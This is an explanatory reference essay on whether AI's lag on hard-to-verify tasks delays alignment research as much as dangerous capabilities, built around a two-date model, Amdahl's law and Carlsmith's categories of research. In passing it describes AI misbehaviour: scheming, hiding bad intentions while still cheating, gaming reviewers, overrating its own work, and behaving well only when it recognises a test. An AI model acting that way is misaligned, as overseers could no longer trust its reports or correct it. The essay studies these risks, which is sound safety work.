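# Whether slow AI progress on hard-to-verify tasks delays safety research as much as dangerous capabilities

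## The argument and the terms it uses

AI systems are improving fastest at work whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. They are improving more slowly at work that takes judgement, such as choosing a research question or deciding what an experiment means. People who study the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether this gap is good news. Some argue that an AI with poor judgement is less dangerous, so slow progress gives researchers more time to learn how to make its successors safe. Others argue that researchers are counting on AI to do much of the safety work, which takes the same judgement, so slow progress also delays safety research and the extra time helps less than it seems to.

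The dispute is about which of two kinds of research AI will speed up first. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able or cheaper to run. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two possible futures, with illustrative dates. In one, AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030, but alignment research, which depends on new ideas and gets less clear feedback, does not speed up much until 2032 and falls far behind. In the other, AI already helps safety researchers greatly in 2030, while capabilities research is limited by computing power rather than labour. By the time AI can speed up capabilities research, in 2032, the key safety problems have been solved. The forecast predicts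 that most areas of capabilities research will speed up before safety research does, based on a model that its author calls highly uncertain.

### Checkable, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

"Takes judgement" is too vague for this argument. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. They take the idea from the alignment researcher Jan Leike.

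A task is crisp, or checkable, if somebody can establish reliably, and without much time or money, whether it has been done successfully. Writing a function that sorts a list of names is checkable because a unit test, a short program that runs the function on known inputs and compares the results with the right answers, shows in a fraction of a second whether the function works on those inputs. Proving a theorem is checkable too. Whether a new method of training a large model beats the old one has a definite answer, but finding it may take a very expensive training run, so a task like that has only some of the advantages of a checkable one.

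A fuzzy task has no clear criteria of success, and competent judges may disagree about the result. Recognising a bus in a picture is fuzzy because nobody can write down a rule for which arrangements of pixels make a bus, yet almost anyone will get it right. So a task can be fuzzy and still easy to supervise, because people can label many pictures and an AI can learn from the labels. Bowkis and colleagues put writing in the same group, and they attribute the fluency of current models to training on human ratings and on the models' own criticism. If they are right, good prose from an AI is weak evidence that it will do well on tasks where human ratings are unreliable.

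A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically wrong. The most important example for alignment is judging whether an experiment shows that a model is honest. If a model answers a thousand questions truthfully, it may be honest, but it may also have picked up signs that it was being tested, or none of the questions may have given it a reason to lie. Reviewers who share a blind spot will all approve the same flawed experiment, and adding more reviewers does not help, because shared errors do not average out as random ones do. An AI trained on their approval then learns to design experiments that reviewers like. Experts have shared such an error before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity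 in 1905.

Few jobs fall wholly into one class. Red teaming, the practice of trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour, takes judgement, even though it looks checkable because the model either misbehaves or it doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues point out that somebody has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, how to interpret what happened and how to present it.

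### Why automatic reward favours checkable tasks

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers have a model attempt a problem many times, score each attempt, and adjust the model to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. A program can score an enormous number of attempts cheaply and by the same standard. Human scoring is slow and expensive, the standard varies between judges, and the model may learn to produce what the judge likes instead of doing the task. Some outcomes also arrive too late to use in training, which needs many thousands of scores. For example, it may be years before anyone knows whether a research direction was a good choice.

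Checkability also helps while the AI is working on a task. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research in April 2026, describes how an AI on a large software job can first write tests and then revise its program against them until the budget runs out. The tests expose many of the AI's bad choices, so poor judgement slows the work but seldom ruins the result. The post distinguishes three kinds of task: those the AI can check itself, those only its developers can readily check during training, and those that are hard for anyone to check. Its author thinks performance drops most when the AI can no longer check its own work. If so, better training signals alone would close only part of the gap in performance.

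An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes in half its attempts. An author at Redwood Research had expected the time horizon on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas to be about four times as long as on the standard set of tasks kept by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities. By early 2026, the author estimated that it was twenty times as long and thought a hundred times was plausible.

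The same author guesses that better judgement comes mostly from pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, or else from reinforcement learning in the relevant field, since good taste in one field carries over poorly to others. By this account, pretraining advances perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole, so judgement would lag but still improve.

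Some people, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, expect reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks to produce general ability that carries over to hard-to-check ones. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will work for hard-to-supervise tasks, where human feedback, the usual supplement, is unreliable. They add that if nobody can tell good work from bad on a task, nobody can measure whether the skill has carried over.

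### The four premises

With these terms, the case against taking comfort from AI's poor judgement has four premises.

1. AI lags on fuzzy tasks: it gets better at them more slowly than at checkable ones.
2. Some dangerous capabilities need fuzzy skills, so the lag postpones them.
3. Alignment research needs fuzzy skills at least as much as those capabilities do.
4. Safety depends on AI help with alignment research arriving in time.

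The conclusion is that the raw delay, meaning how much later a dangerous capability arrives because of the lag, overstates the benefit to safety.

Recent measurements support a moderate form of the first premise. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that AI progress clearly accelerated around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. But its measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and the research group warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR's November 2026 tests included some of those tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet the METR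 report behind that news story, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well.

Repeated failure can also hide progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a 2026 LessWrong post, tested whether twelve models released over three years could reproduce an experiment from a 2018 AI safety paper, and marked each attempt against fourteen requirements. Judged simply as right or wrong, nearly every attempt failed until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The early attempts were so poor that in 2023 the task would have looked impossible to grade, so calling a task "unverifiable" may sometimes reflect the limits of current models more than the nature of the task. One coding task with a known answer can't show that research judgement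 is improving in the same hidden way, but the result makes it risky to assume that progress on hard-to-verify tasks will keep lagging.

A dangerous capability is one that would let an AI system, or people using it, cause a catastrophe. The second premise covers only some of these capabilities because they don't all seem to depend on judgement. Several candidates seem to need it, such as carrying a covert plan through months of surprises or directing AI research without human help. Breaking into computers is easier to verify because an intrusion either works or fails, and an author at Redwood Research found AIs already quite good at it in early 2026. Capabilities like this may face hardly any raw delay.

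The main reason for the third premise is the difference in the feedback researchers can get. A capabilities researcher trains a model, runs it on a benchmark, changes something and tries again. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a powerful system would do serious harm once people rely on it, and cannot safely find out by deploying it. The researcher therefore studies substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and has to judge what they imply about the powerful system. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of how well models judge proposals for safety research, also observes that progress on many safety questions cannot be scored automatically. When a Redwood Research author tried to automate small safety projects, the AI could complete stretches of fairly straightforward work that would take a person a day to a few weeks. The biggest remaining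 obstacle was its poor judgement, including a tendency to rate work as good when it wasn't. Not all alignment research is fuzzy, and most of the disagreement is about how much of it is and whether that part can be put off.

The fourth premise rests on AI companies' plans for alignment. According to frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, their main strategy is to have AI speed up safety research, so that methods of control improve along with the systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) why they may have little choice. Once AI does much of the work of building better AI, progress could become very fast, and human researchers are too few and too slow to keep up unless the safety problem turns out to be small. Charlie Griffin, who wrote *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) for colleagues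 at the UK AI Security Institute, judges success by whether researchers solve alignment for a given level of capability before that level arrives.

### What follows, and who disputes it

The modest conclusion needs only some overlap between the skills that make AI dangerous and the skills that would make it useful to alignment researchers. In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith notes that the time available for alignment work still matters even when AIs do most of it. But a year is worth more with AIs that can do the research well, and the lag may mostly add years without them.

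A stronger conclusion is that the lag has no net benefit for safety, or a negative one. There would be no benefit if AI help is delayed as long as the danger is and human researchers achieve little in the meantime. The effect would be negative if AI help is delayed longer than the danger and the resulting harm to safety outweighs the value of the extra human work. It could also be negative if AI acquires judgement only as a by-product of ever heavier training on checkable tasks. AI help would then arrive late. Carlsmith warns that the systems which finally have judgement might also be much more powerful and more likely to be scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective), which would give researchers less reason to trust their help.

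The effect of rejecting a premise depends on which one is false. If human researchers could make AI safe on their own, they would get the full benefit of every extra year. If alignment research needed little fuzzy skill, the lag would be even better news, because AI could do safety research before dangerous capabilities arrived. But if dangerous capabilities need no fuzzy skill, the lag doesn't delay them and only slows safety research. Someone who rejects the second premise, that dangerous capabilities need fuzzy skill, is therefore more worried than someone who accepts it.

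The main parties disagree most about the third premise. Carlsmith accepts that AI help must come in time, but he holds a weaker form of the third premise because he thinks much alignment research can be tested by experiment. He also takes limited comfort from the fact that trouble with evaluation slows capabilities research too. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team holds a strong form of the premise, arguing that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research than in capabilities research and that AI could get them wrong without anyone noticing. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, grants the first premise in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) and reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. But he denies that this must delay automated alignment research, arguing that researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas and spend only a small part of their time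 on decisions of taste.

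## How to measure whether a delay helps safety

The value of a year's delay depends on the safety work that people and AI systems do in that year, so the number of years gained is a poor measure on its own. The order in which technologies arrive also matters. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes the idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that make it safer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in 2002. It is hard to apply to AI because the same systems can speed up both dangerous and protective research.

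### Two feedback loops

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith pictures a single AI developer and tracks its capability frontier and its safety range. The capability frontier is the level of the most capable AI the developer has built. The safety range extends up to the most capable AI the developer knows how to make safe. If the frontier moves beyond the safety range, the developer may lose control of its AI.

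AI systems can improve both capabilities and safety. In the capabilities feedback loop, better systems do more of the research that produces still better systems, so the frontier advances faster and faster. In the safety feedback loop, the developer has the AI systems it can already use safely work on alignment research, risk estimates and ways to restrain development. That work lets it use more capable systems safely, and those systems then help with more of the same work.

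The safety loop can protect people by extending the safety range fast enough to stay ahead of the frontier, or by helping them hold the frontier back. Carlsmith mentions a drawback of holding it back in a footnote, which is that if AI stops improving, the safety loop stops getting better helpers. Slow progress on judgement isn't a deliberate choice, but it has a similar drawback.

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period when AI systems can radically improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He isn't sure there will be one. The two abilities might arrive together, progress might be so fast that the period ends almost immediately, or researchers might fail to get useful work out of systems capable of it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses Carlsmith's idea to argue that competition makes such a period less useful for safety. When developers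 race, each generation of AI has less time to contribute to safety research before a stronger one arrives, and developers have more reason to assign people and AIs to capabilities instead.

One of Carlsmith's practical worries is that the skills needed for safety work will arrive much later than the skills needed to automate capabilities research. His picture doesn't show this well because it puts all AI ability on one scale. A commenter on the essay called that an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one in a toy model, and Carlsmith replied that he had chosen simplicity over detail. The simplification matters a great deal for the question of lagging judgement, because an AI may be very good at breaking into computers and poor at interpreting an experiment, and no single level describes both. It is clearer to use separate dates for when the danger arrives and when useful help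 with safety arrives.

### A deadline, not a race

Charlie Griffin's test in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* is whether the solution comes before the capability does. He uses this deadline because progress in alignment and capabilities research has no common unit, so asking whether one will speed up "as fast as" the other has no exact meaning. One field may also need more research than the other. Griffin first compares the two speeds, as people often do, but corrects this in a footnote.

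Whether safety research finishes before a dangerous capability arrives depends on how much work each still needs, as well as how much AI speeds each up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the capability would take forty years of research at human speed and making it safe would take six. If AI makes capabilities research ten times faster and safety research only twice as fast, the capability arrives in four years and the safety work is done in three, despite its much smaller speedup. Now suppose the capability would take ten years at human speed and the safety work thirty. If AI makes capabilities research five times faster and safety research ten times faster, the capability arrives in two years and the safety work takes three. The safety work then finishes a year late, even though AI sped it up more.

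Griffin adds that if AI advances very quickly, an incomplete safety solution may give little or no protection, even if it is 90% complete when the AI system arrives.

### A model with two dates

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. It counts the safety work completed by the time a dangerous capability arrives:

S = hD + a(D − A)

Here h is the safety work that human researchers do each year, and a is the work that AI adds each year once it starts helping. The danger arrives after D years, and AI starts helping after A years. Human researchers work for all D years, while AI contributes only during the last D − A years.

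The formula assumes that the danger arrives no earlier than the help. Carlsmith's fifth essay, on automating alignment research, offers some support for this, since Carlsmith expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control could also do alignment research as well as top human experts. But A is the date when researchers can get that work out of the AI and use it, which could be much later than when the AI becomes able to do it. If the help would come only after the danger, AI adds no help in time and S equals hD.

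Let one unit be the work people do in a year, so h = 1, and let AI add three units a year. If AI starts helping in year 2 and the danger arrives in year 4, people contribute four units and AI contributes six. The table compares this starting point with three kinds of delay.

| Case | Danger arrives (D) | Help begins (A) | Human work | AI work | Total (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Year 4 | Year 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
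| Danger 3 years later | Year 7 | Year 2 | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| Danger and help both 3 years later | Year 7 | Year 5 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Danger 1 year later, help 3 years later | Year 5 | Year 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Someone who hopes that AI's poor judgement will give safety research more time usually imagines that it delays only the danger. If the danger comes three years later and AI works on safety throughout those years, the total safety work rises by twelve units, which more than doubles it. If AI's help with safety also comes three years later, AI still has only two years to work before the danger arrives. The total then rises by only three units, all done by people. A nine-month delay to the danger alone would add the same amount of safety work.

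In the last row, the danger comes later, but researchers have completed half as much safety work by the time it arrives, because they gain one year of human work and lose two years of AI help. Safety work can also fall when the dangerous capability needs no judgement. If the danger stays at year 4 and AI help slips from year 2 to year 3, the total safety work falls from ten to seven.

All these cases follow from one equation:

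change in S = (h + a) × delay to the danger − a × delay to the help

Delaying dangerous capabilities by a year adds a year of safety research by both people (h) and AI (a). Delaying AI's help with that research by a year removes a, the work AI would have done in that year. If both delays are the same length, the AI terms cancel and only the human work remains.

Setting the change to zero gives the break-even point. A delay neither helps nor harms when

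delay to the danger ÷ delay to the help = a/(h + a)

With h = 1 and a = 3, the ratio is 3/4. For each year that poor judgement delays AI help, it must delay the danger by at least nine months, or safety research ends up behind. The ratio depends heavily on how useful the help would have been. If AI doubled the pace of safety work, a six-month delay in the danger would be enough. If AI made the work ten times faster, the danger would have to be delayed by almost eleven months for every year.

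So people who disagree about the value of AI help should also disagree about the value of the lag. Carlsmith describes views on which AI will be unhelpful or unsafe for alignment research until people have made radical progress on their own. On those views, a is close to zero until that progress comes, and almost any delay to the danger is welcome. Carlsmith attributes a more pessimistic version to the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. They think even people will need enhancement before they can solve the problem, for example by simulating a human brain on a computer. In the model, h would then also be small, and extra years would mainly give time to develop better researchers.

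The same arithmetic applies to a deliberate pause. If everyone stops advancing AI for three years, starting before year 2, both dates come later, as in the third row of the table. If they stop between years 2 and 4, only the dangerous capabilities come later, and existing AI systems can do safety research during the pause. Carlsmith gives this as a reason to save a limited capacity for restraint for the sweet spot. He also doubts that this capacity is fixed, since an early pause could give governments and companies practice at pausing. And he thinks people would be right to distrust a developer that races toward dangerous capabilities and promises to stop at the last moment.

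### Work that stays at human speed

The model treats AI help as a single amount, but AI will probably speed up some parts of safety research much more than others. The slow parts then limit how much faster the whole can go. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, after a 1967 result about computers with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI agents, which take over the routine parts of a job but still need a person for the parts that are new to them.

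Take a safety project that would occupy people for ten months, three of them spent on judgement and seven on work such as programming and running experiments. If AI does the second part ten times faster, it takes 0.7 months instead of seven. The judgement still takes three, so the project takes 3.7 months and the whole goes about 2.7 times faster. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take three months, and the overall gain would be 3.3 times. In general, if a share u of the work stays at human speed and the rest goes s times faster, then

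overall speed-up = 1 / (u + (1 − u)/s)

The share of a job that gets faster often matters more than how much faster it gets. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives an example in which generating candidate designs takes a fifth of the total time. Making that stage twenty times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster.

This limit makes the two-date model's starting figures look generous, because they assume that people and AI together do four times as much work a year as people alone. If AI does its share ten times faster than people would, a fourfold gain requires that no more than a sixth of the work stay at human speed. With 30% at human speed, AI adds about 1.7 units a year instead of three, and the total in the starting case falls from ten units to 7.4.

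The limit also weakens one conclusion. The third row of the table assumed that all AI help is delayed along with the danger, but poor judgement need not delay help with programming or running experiments. Suppose that help arrives on time and makes 70% of the work ten times faster, while only help with the remaining 30% is delayed along with the danger. Each extra year then adds 2.7 units of safety work instead of one, and three extra years add about eight. That is still far less than the thirty units they would have added if AI had been able to do all the work ten times faster throughout.

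The limit is less firm if researchers can make up for scarce judgement with more of what AI does well. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job with fixed proportions, but *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions the alternative of using agents to take on more routine problems in the same time. Safety researchers might, for instance, run a hundred variants of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. *Between Spark and Silicon* also warns that real work doesn't proceed strictly one stage after another, and that AI may speed up the other stages too.

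*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts a number on such substitution. Its economic model gives the most research that people and AI could produce when AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited computing power:

maximum research = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

L is human research labour, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, no substitution is possible and the formula gives the same ceiling as Amdahl's law, 3.3 times human output when AI can do 70% of the tasks. If σ is one half, the ceiling rises to about eleven times, so a modest ability to swap experiments for judgement would more than triple it. Economists use formulas like this for whole economies, and nobody knows the right value of σ for alignment research. The paper is about AI research in general, and it concludes that tasks only people can do will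 eventually set the overall pace if their share shrinks too slowly. The same limit can therefore slow capabilities research and postpone the danger.

### What the model leaves out

The two-date model assumes that people do the same amount of safety work every year. If the field grows, later years add more work than earlier ones. For example, if human output began at one unit and rose by a quarter each year, the fifth, sixth and seventh years would add about nine units of human work instead of three. A delay that postponed danger and AI help equally would then be worth about three times what the table shows. The gain could be smaller, because researchers tend to solve the easier problems first.

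Some work also has to happen in sequence. If four year-long experiments each depend on the previous result, they take four years, however many researchers or AI agents are available. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that limits on how much research can proceed at once could slow or prevent an acceleration in technology as a whole, even after AI has automated research and development. Such limits make calendar time more valuable for safety than the total S suggests. Suppose one essential line of safety work needs six years and AI cannot shorten it. Safety then fails if the danger arrives in year 4, whatever AI contributes. If a delay pushes both the danger and AI's help back three years, the danger arrives in year 7 and safety may succeed. This is probably the best reason to value a delay that holds back both.

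More safety work is not always enough. Griffin's test requires researchers to finish the safety work needed for a given capability, and we can't tell from S alone whether they have. In the example, the three extra units from an equal delay let researchers meet the requirement if the dangerous system needs twelve units of safety work, but not if it needs twenty. The requirement may also rise during the delay if, as Carlsmith warns, AI that acquires judgement late is much more powerful by then. If it rises by more than three units, an equal delay leaves researchers further from meeting it than they would have been without the delay.

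In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan analyzes limits on AI development when the need for safety knowledge rises with capability. The paper models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. More capable systems bring a higher monthly risk of catastrophe, which safety knowledge reduces. The worked scenario takes its main figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In this scenario, AI developed at full speed goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything in eighteen months, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of it.

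Gan then supposes that a regulator caps the monthly risk and allows at most a year of delay, so development can take up to thirty months. Without any protection, the risk from operating the final system is about 57 times the cap. Safety knowledge must halve that risk almost six times, and each halving takes 2.9 months even if all the computing power goes to safety research. The minimum is therefore a little over seventeen months, which is within the limit. But if safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum would be over thirty-four months, and no plan would meet both limits. AI with poor judgement could lower productivity in this way.

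Gan's figures illustrate one group's judgements and are not measurements. The scenario also leaves out the safety feedback loop, in which better AI improves safety research. It assumes that better AI makes capabilities research up to ten times faster for the same computing power, while a month of safety research at the usual share of computing power always provides the same protection. Including the safety feedback loop would make the scenario less gloomy.

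Waiting can be dangerous because people keep using the AI systems they already have. Gan separates the risk of operating a system from the risk of building a stronger one. Early in the scenario, operating the existing system carries a risk of about 0.2% a month, so pausing for a year adds little risk. Near the end of the full-speed path, that risk exceeds 40% a month. This counts against pausing late, when AI help is most useful, unless the precautions are much better than those in the scenario.

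The model also counts all research as progress. But research with the unnoticed errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues could make a dangerous system look safe, and such research should lower S.

Nobody has good values for h and a. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Chan, Padarath et al. (2026) write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that nobody has answered even the simpler question of whether AI speeds up safety researchers less than their colleagues. They suspect that safety research may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure.

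Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies track the difference. The easiest ways are to test AI on both kinds of research and to ask staff in each field how much faster AI makes them. Randomised trials comparing people with AI could also reveal a gap, but they take much more effort. Staff surveys can mislead because a researcher who cannot tell good alignment work from bad may feel much faster without being more useful. Still, surveying safety and capabilities teams at the same company would give a first estimate of a, and repeating the survey would show whether the gap is closing.

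## Which parts of alignment research are hard to verify

How much AI can add to safety work depends partly on how much of that work people can check. If researchers can tell good alignment research from bad, they can train AI to produce good research and can throw out the rest. Otherwise, the work either stays at human speed or gets faster without anyone knowing whether it is right. Carlsmith divides research into three groups, according to whether it can be judged by a number, by the methods of ordinary science, or only by argument. Alignment research includes all three.

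### A number, an experiment or an argument

Research is easiest to judge when it aims to improve a number. A developer can measure how well a language model predicts text from the internet, and a training method that improves the score is better by that standard, regardless of anyone's opinion. Some alignment research works the same way. A team might measure how often a model deceives users in a fixed set of test conversations, change the training, and repeat the test. If deception falls from 12% of conversations to 3%, the change worked, at least by that measure. Researchers can do the same for flattery, or for written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer.

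Finding out what such a number means usually takes what Carlsmith calls normal science. One of his examples is an experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model not to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model stopped stating those intentions but kept cheating, so a team that tracked only the stated intentions would have thought the training had worked.

In normal science, researchers have to judge whether an experiment was a good one, which explanation fits the results and what to try next. No score settles these questions, but an explanation has to agree with the existing data and usually makes predictions that another experiment can test. Carlsmith includes mathematics in this group because people have long been fairly good at telling whether a proof is correct. Most studies of how training changes a model's behaviour also belong in it. For example, Betley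 and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on insecure code became notably misaligned. Anyone with a theory about why can test it by training another model on different data.

Carlsmith trusts this kind of judging because the sciences have made clear progress and their experts often agree. Research is harder to judge in fields where experiments are harder to do. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. People who experiment on AI models have an advantage over both, since they can inspect and alter a model's inner workings and repeat a test at computer speed. That advantage would shrink if scheming began in pretraining, because each experiment might then need an expensive training run.

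Carlsmith's third group is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. His main examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debate. In alignment, it includes threat models (accounts of how an AI could come to cause a catastrophe), proposals for new research agendas, attempts to define what an agent is, and safety assessments. Often there is a right answer, but people learn it too late to use it. For example, a developer has to judge an argument that the next model won't kill everyone before finding out whether it is correct.

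People have a much weaker record of settling such questions. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests a social reason. In science, the few people who see the right answer early from indirect hints can collect evidence until everyone else has to accept it. Philosophers have no such way to end an argument, so bad ideas last, and the people who hold them can rise in the profession and hire others who agree.

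Conceptual questions also differ in how much feedback they give. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), points out that people can test their forecasting methods on events that have already happened, and their methods of assessing safety on systems that could do less harm. In philosophy, especially ethics, they can see which views people settle on but can never check whether those views are true. Safety assessments are therefore somewhat easier to check than grouping them with philosophy suggests. A developer could compare its assessments of earlier models with how those models behaved. But a good record would be reassuring only if the next model resembled the earlier ones in the ways that matter.

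### Hard to think of, easy to check

Carlsmith uses "conceptual" to describe how people judge an idea, not how deep or original it is. His test case is Einstein's theory of relativity, an enormous breakthrough that counts as normal science because physicists could check its mathematics and compare its predictions with observations. An idea that takes genius to produce can therefore be fairly easy to judge. Simpler decisions can still be hard to check. For example, it takes no genius to decide how much ten routine test results should reassure a developer, but there may be no experiment that shows whether the decision was right.

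An idea can also move from one group to another. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed making AI safer through debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. Carlsmith counts the proposal as conceptual because nobody could properly test it at the time, and says it would have been empirical if researchers could have tried it right away. Better models have since made such tests possible. Progress in AI can make old alignment questions easier to check, but more capable systems also raise new questions that nobody can test yet.

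Mathematical work on alignment is often easy to verify in some parts and hard in others. Suppose an AI proves that a system meets a formal definition of honesty. A computer can check the proof, but not whether the definition captures what people mean by honesty. Carlsmith thinks much of the value of formal alignment work is supposed to come from the definitions, and he counts choosing them as conceptual work. AI's strength in mathematics may therefore help alignment researchers less than it helps mathematicians.

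### The ideas an AI leaves out

The commenter who explained why bad ideas last in philosophy also called Carlsmith's three groups a distraction, arguing that all that matters is how easy progress is to verify. Carlsmith agreed that this is what matters in the end, but he wanted to explain why some work is easier to verify. He thinks experiments and formal methods are among the main reasons. This explanation is useful because it suggests how a hard question might become easier, for instance when somebody invents a relevant experiment.

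A different commenter raised a more serious objection, using an example from brain science. The commenter had found two published figures for how long cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they use to signal to each other, one of about one millisecond and another of about ten. Repeating the experiments would presumably give the same two figures. The commenter's explanation was that the chemicals leave the gap between cells before cells reabsorb them, and that one team had mistaken the first process for the second. Noticing a hidden assumption like this takes conceptual thought, even in an experimental science. The commenter expected that some alignment experiments also don't measure what researchers think they do.

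Carlsmith replied that producing the explanation takes conceptual thought, but that scientists can probably test it once an AI has suggested it. The commenter answered that this helps only with ideas the AI suggests. If an AI reviews a paper and points out a missing idea, a researcher can usually check whether the AI is right, but has nothing to check if the AI reports that nothing is missing. Training an AI on ideas that people can verify doesn't show how many others it overlooks.

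*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* describes a similar problem with delegation in general. It compares alignment work handed to AI with household goods that have flaws the buyer didn't know to look for. The post traces its disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to this problem, though it says delegating alignment to AI would make sense if checking were generally easy.

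Carlsmith thinks the problem of missing ideas is real but not unique to alignment, provided the AI isn't deliberately holding ideas back. Developers who ask an AI for a more efficient model design can test each suggestion, but they also never learn which better designs it missed. This answers his question of whether alignment is harder to automate than other fields. It is less reassuring about safety, because overlooking a better design wastes computing power, while overlooking a threat could leave a dangerous system in use.

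A third commenter suggested a lower standard, under which an AI should raise the considerations it knows about and not miss many more than human researchers do. Researchers could test this by planting flaws in papers and comparing how many the AI and human reviewers find. But the test would cover only the kinds of flaw that someone had already thought of.

### Judgement inside checkable work

Even research that produces a clear number begins and ends with judgement. In 2023, Burns and colleagues studied whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

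performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

A strong model trained on a weak model's answers can be judged by how much of the gap it closes between the weak model's score and the score it would reach if trained on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model scores 75% after training on its answers, and training on correct answers would bring it to 80%, it has closed three quarters of the gap. An AI can try thousands of ways to raise that fraction without understanding why it matters. But somebody had to think of the experiment and choose the measure, and must still decide what a result about two language models implies for people supervising a superhuman one.

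Bowkis and colleagues note that when an AI does the red teaming, its choices about what to look for also affect the larger judgements people later make from the results, such as whether an experiment was valid. Their paper sketches how the division of work might change as AI takes on more of the research.

| Part of the research | Early automation | Late automation |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a chosen measure, building tests, monitoring models | AI | AI |
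| Inventing measures and new lines of research | People | AI |
| Combining evidence into a safety assessment | People | Increasingly AI |
| Setting overall direction and dividing resources | People | People, with AI proposing directions |

In the early stage, people still make most of the judgements that safety depends on. They decide whether results will hold outside the experiment, whether the tests cover enough situations, and whether a model has become safer or has only learned to score well. Bowkis and colleagues compare people's role in the late stage to that of a funding body that reviews what its grants have produced. By then, the AI's safety assessments may use concepts that the reviewers don't know.

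The two stages are illustrative, and the paper gives no dates for them. But they show why success in the early stage is weak evidence about the late one. If an AI has raised a hundred scores that people chose, we know it can optimise, but we know very little about whether it would choose good scores itself. AI could therefore become useful for choosing measures much later than for raising scores on them.

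### How much conceptual work is needed

Carlsmith has met people who think conceptual research is basically the only alignment research that matters, and others who think it is basically irrelevant. He thinks the need for it depends on the goal. For safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, he assumes researchers will need a lot more conceptual work. An intermediate goal is an AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that reaching this goal won't require a major conceptual advance that experiments can't check, and that researchers would mainly need far more experimental work of the sort they already do.

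Carlsmith suggests that developers may not need to do much conceptual research before building an AI that can do it, just as building an AI that can do physics wouldn't necessarily require them to make much progress in physics. He also doubts that deep understanding has to come from argument alone, since engineers learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors largely through experiments and mathematics.

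Some critics reply that the most important experiment is impossible, because nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to seize power and see what it does. Carlsmith accepts this, but notes that people often predict untested situations well. For example, he can be confident that someone he knows well won't stab him before he hands that person a knife. The comparison is weaker for an AI that behaves well only because it recognises a test, a kind of deception that Carlsmith calls a crucial problem.

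If he is right about the intermediate goal, much of the hardest-to-check work can wait until a trustworthy AI can help with it. Otherwise, people must do that work at human speed or rely on AI they have no good reason to trust.

One difficulty is that judging whether the AI doing the research is trustworthy is itself partly conceptual work. Carlsmith concedes this, but observes that safety cases for aircraft and nuclear power also require people to combine many kinds of evidence. He doubts that a safety case for the AI would require more new conceptual work than people could do without AI. Developers might also restrict what the AI can do, so that safety doesn't depend on its motives.

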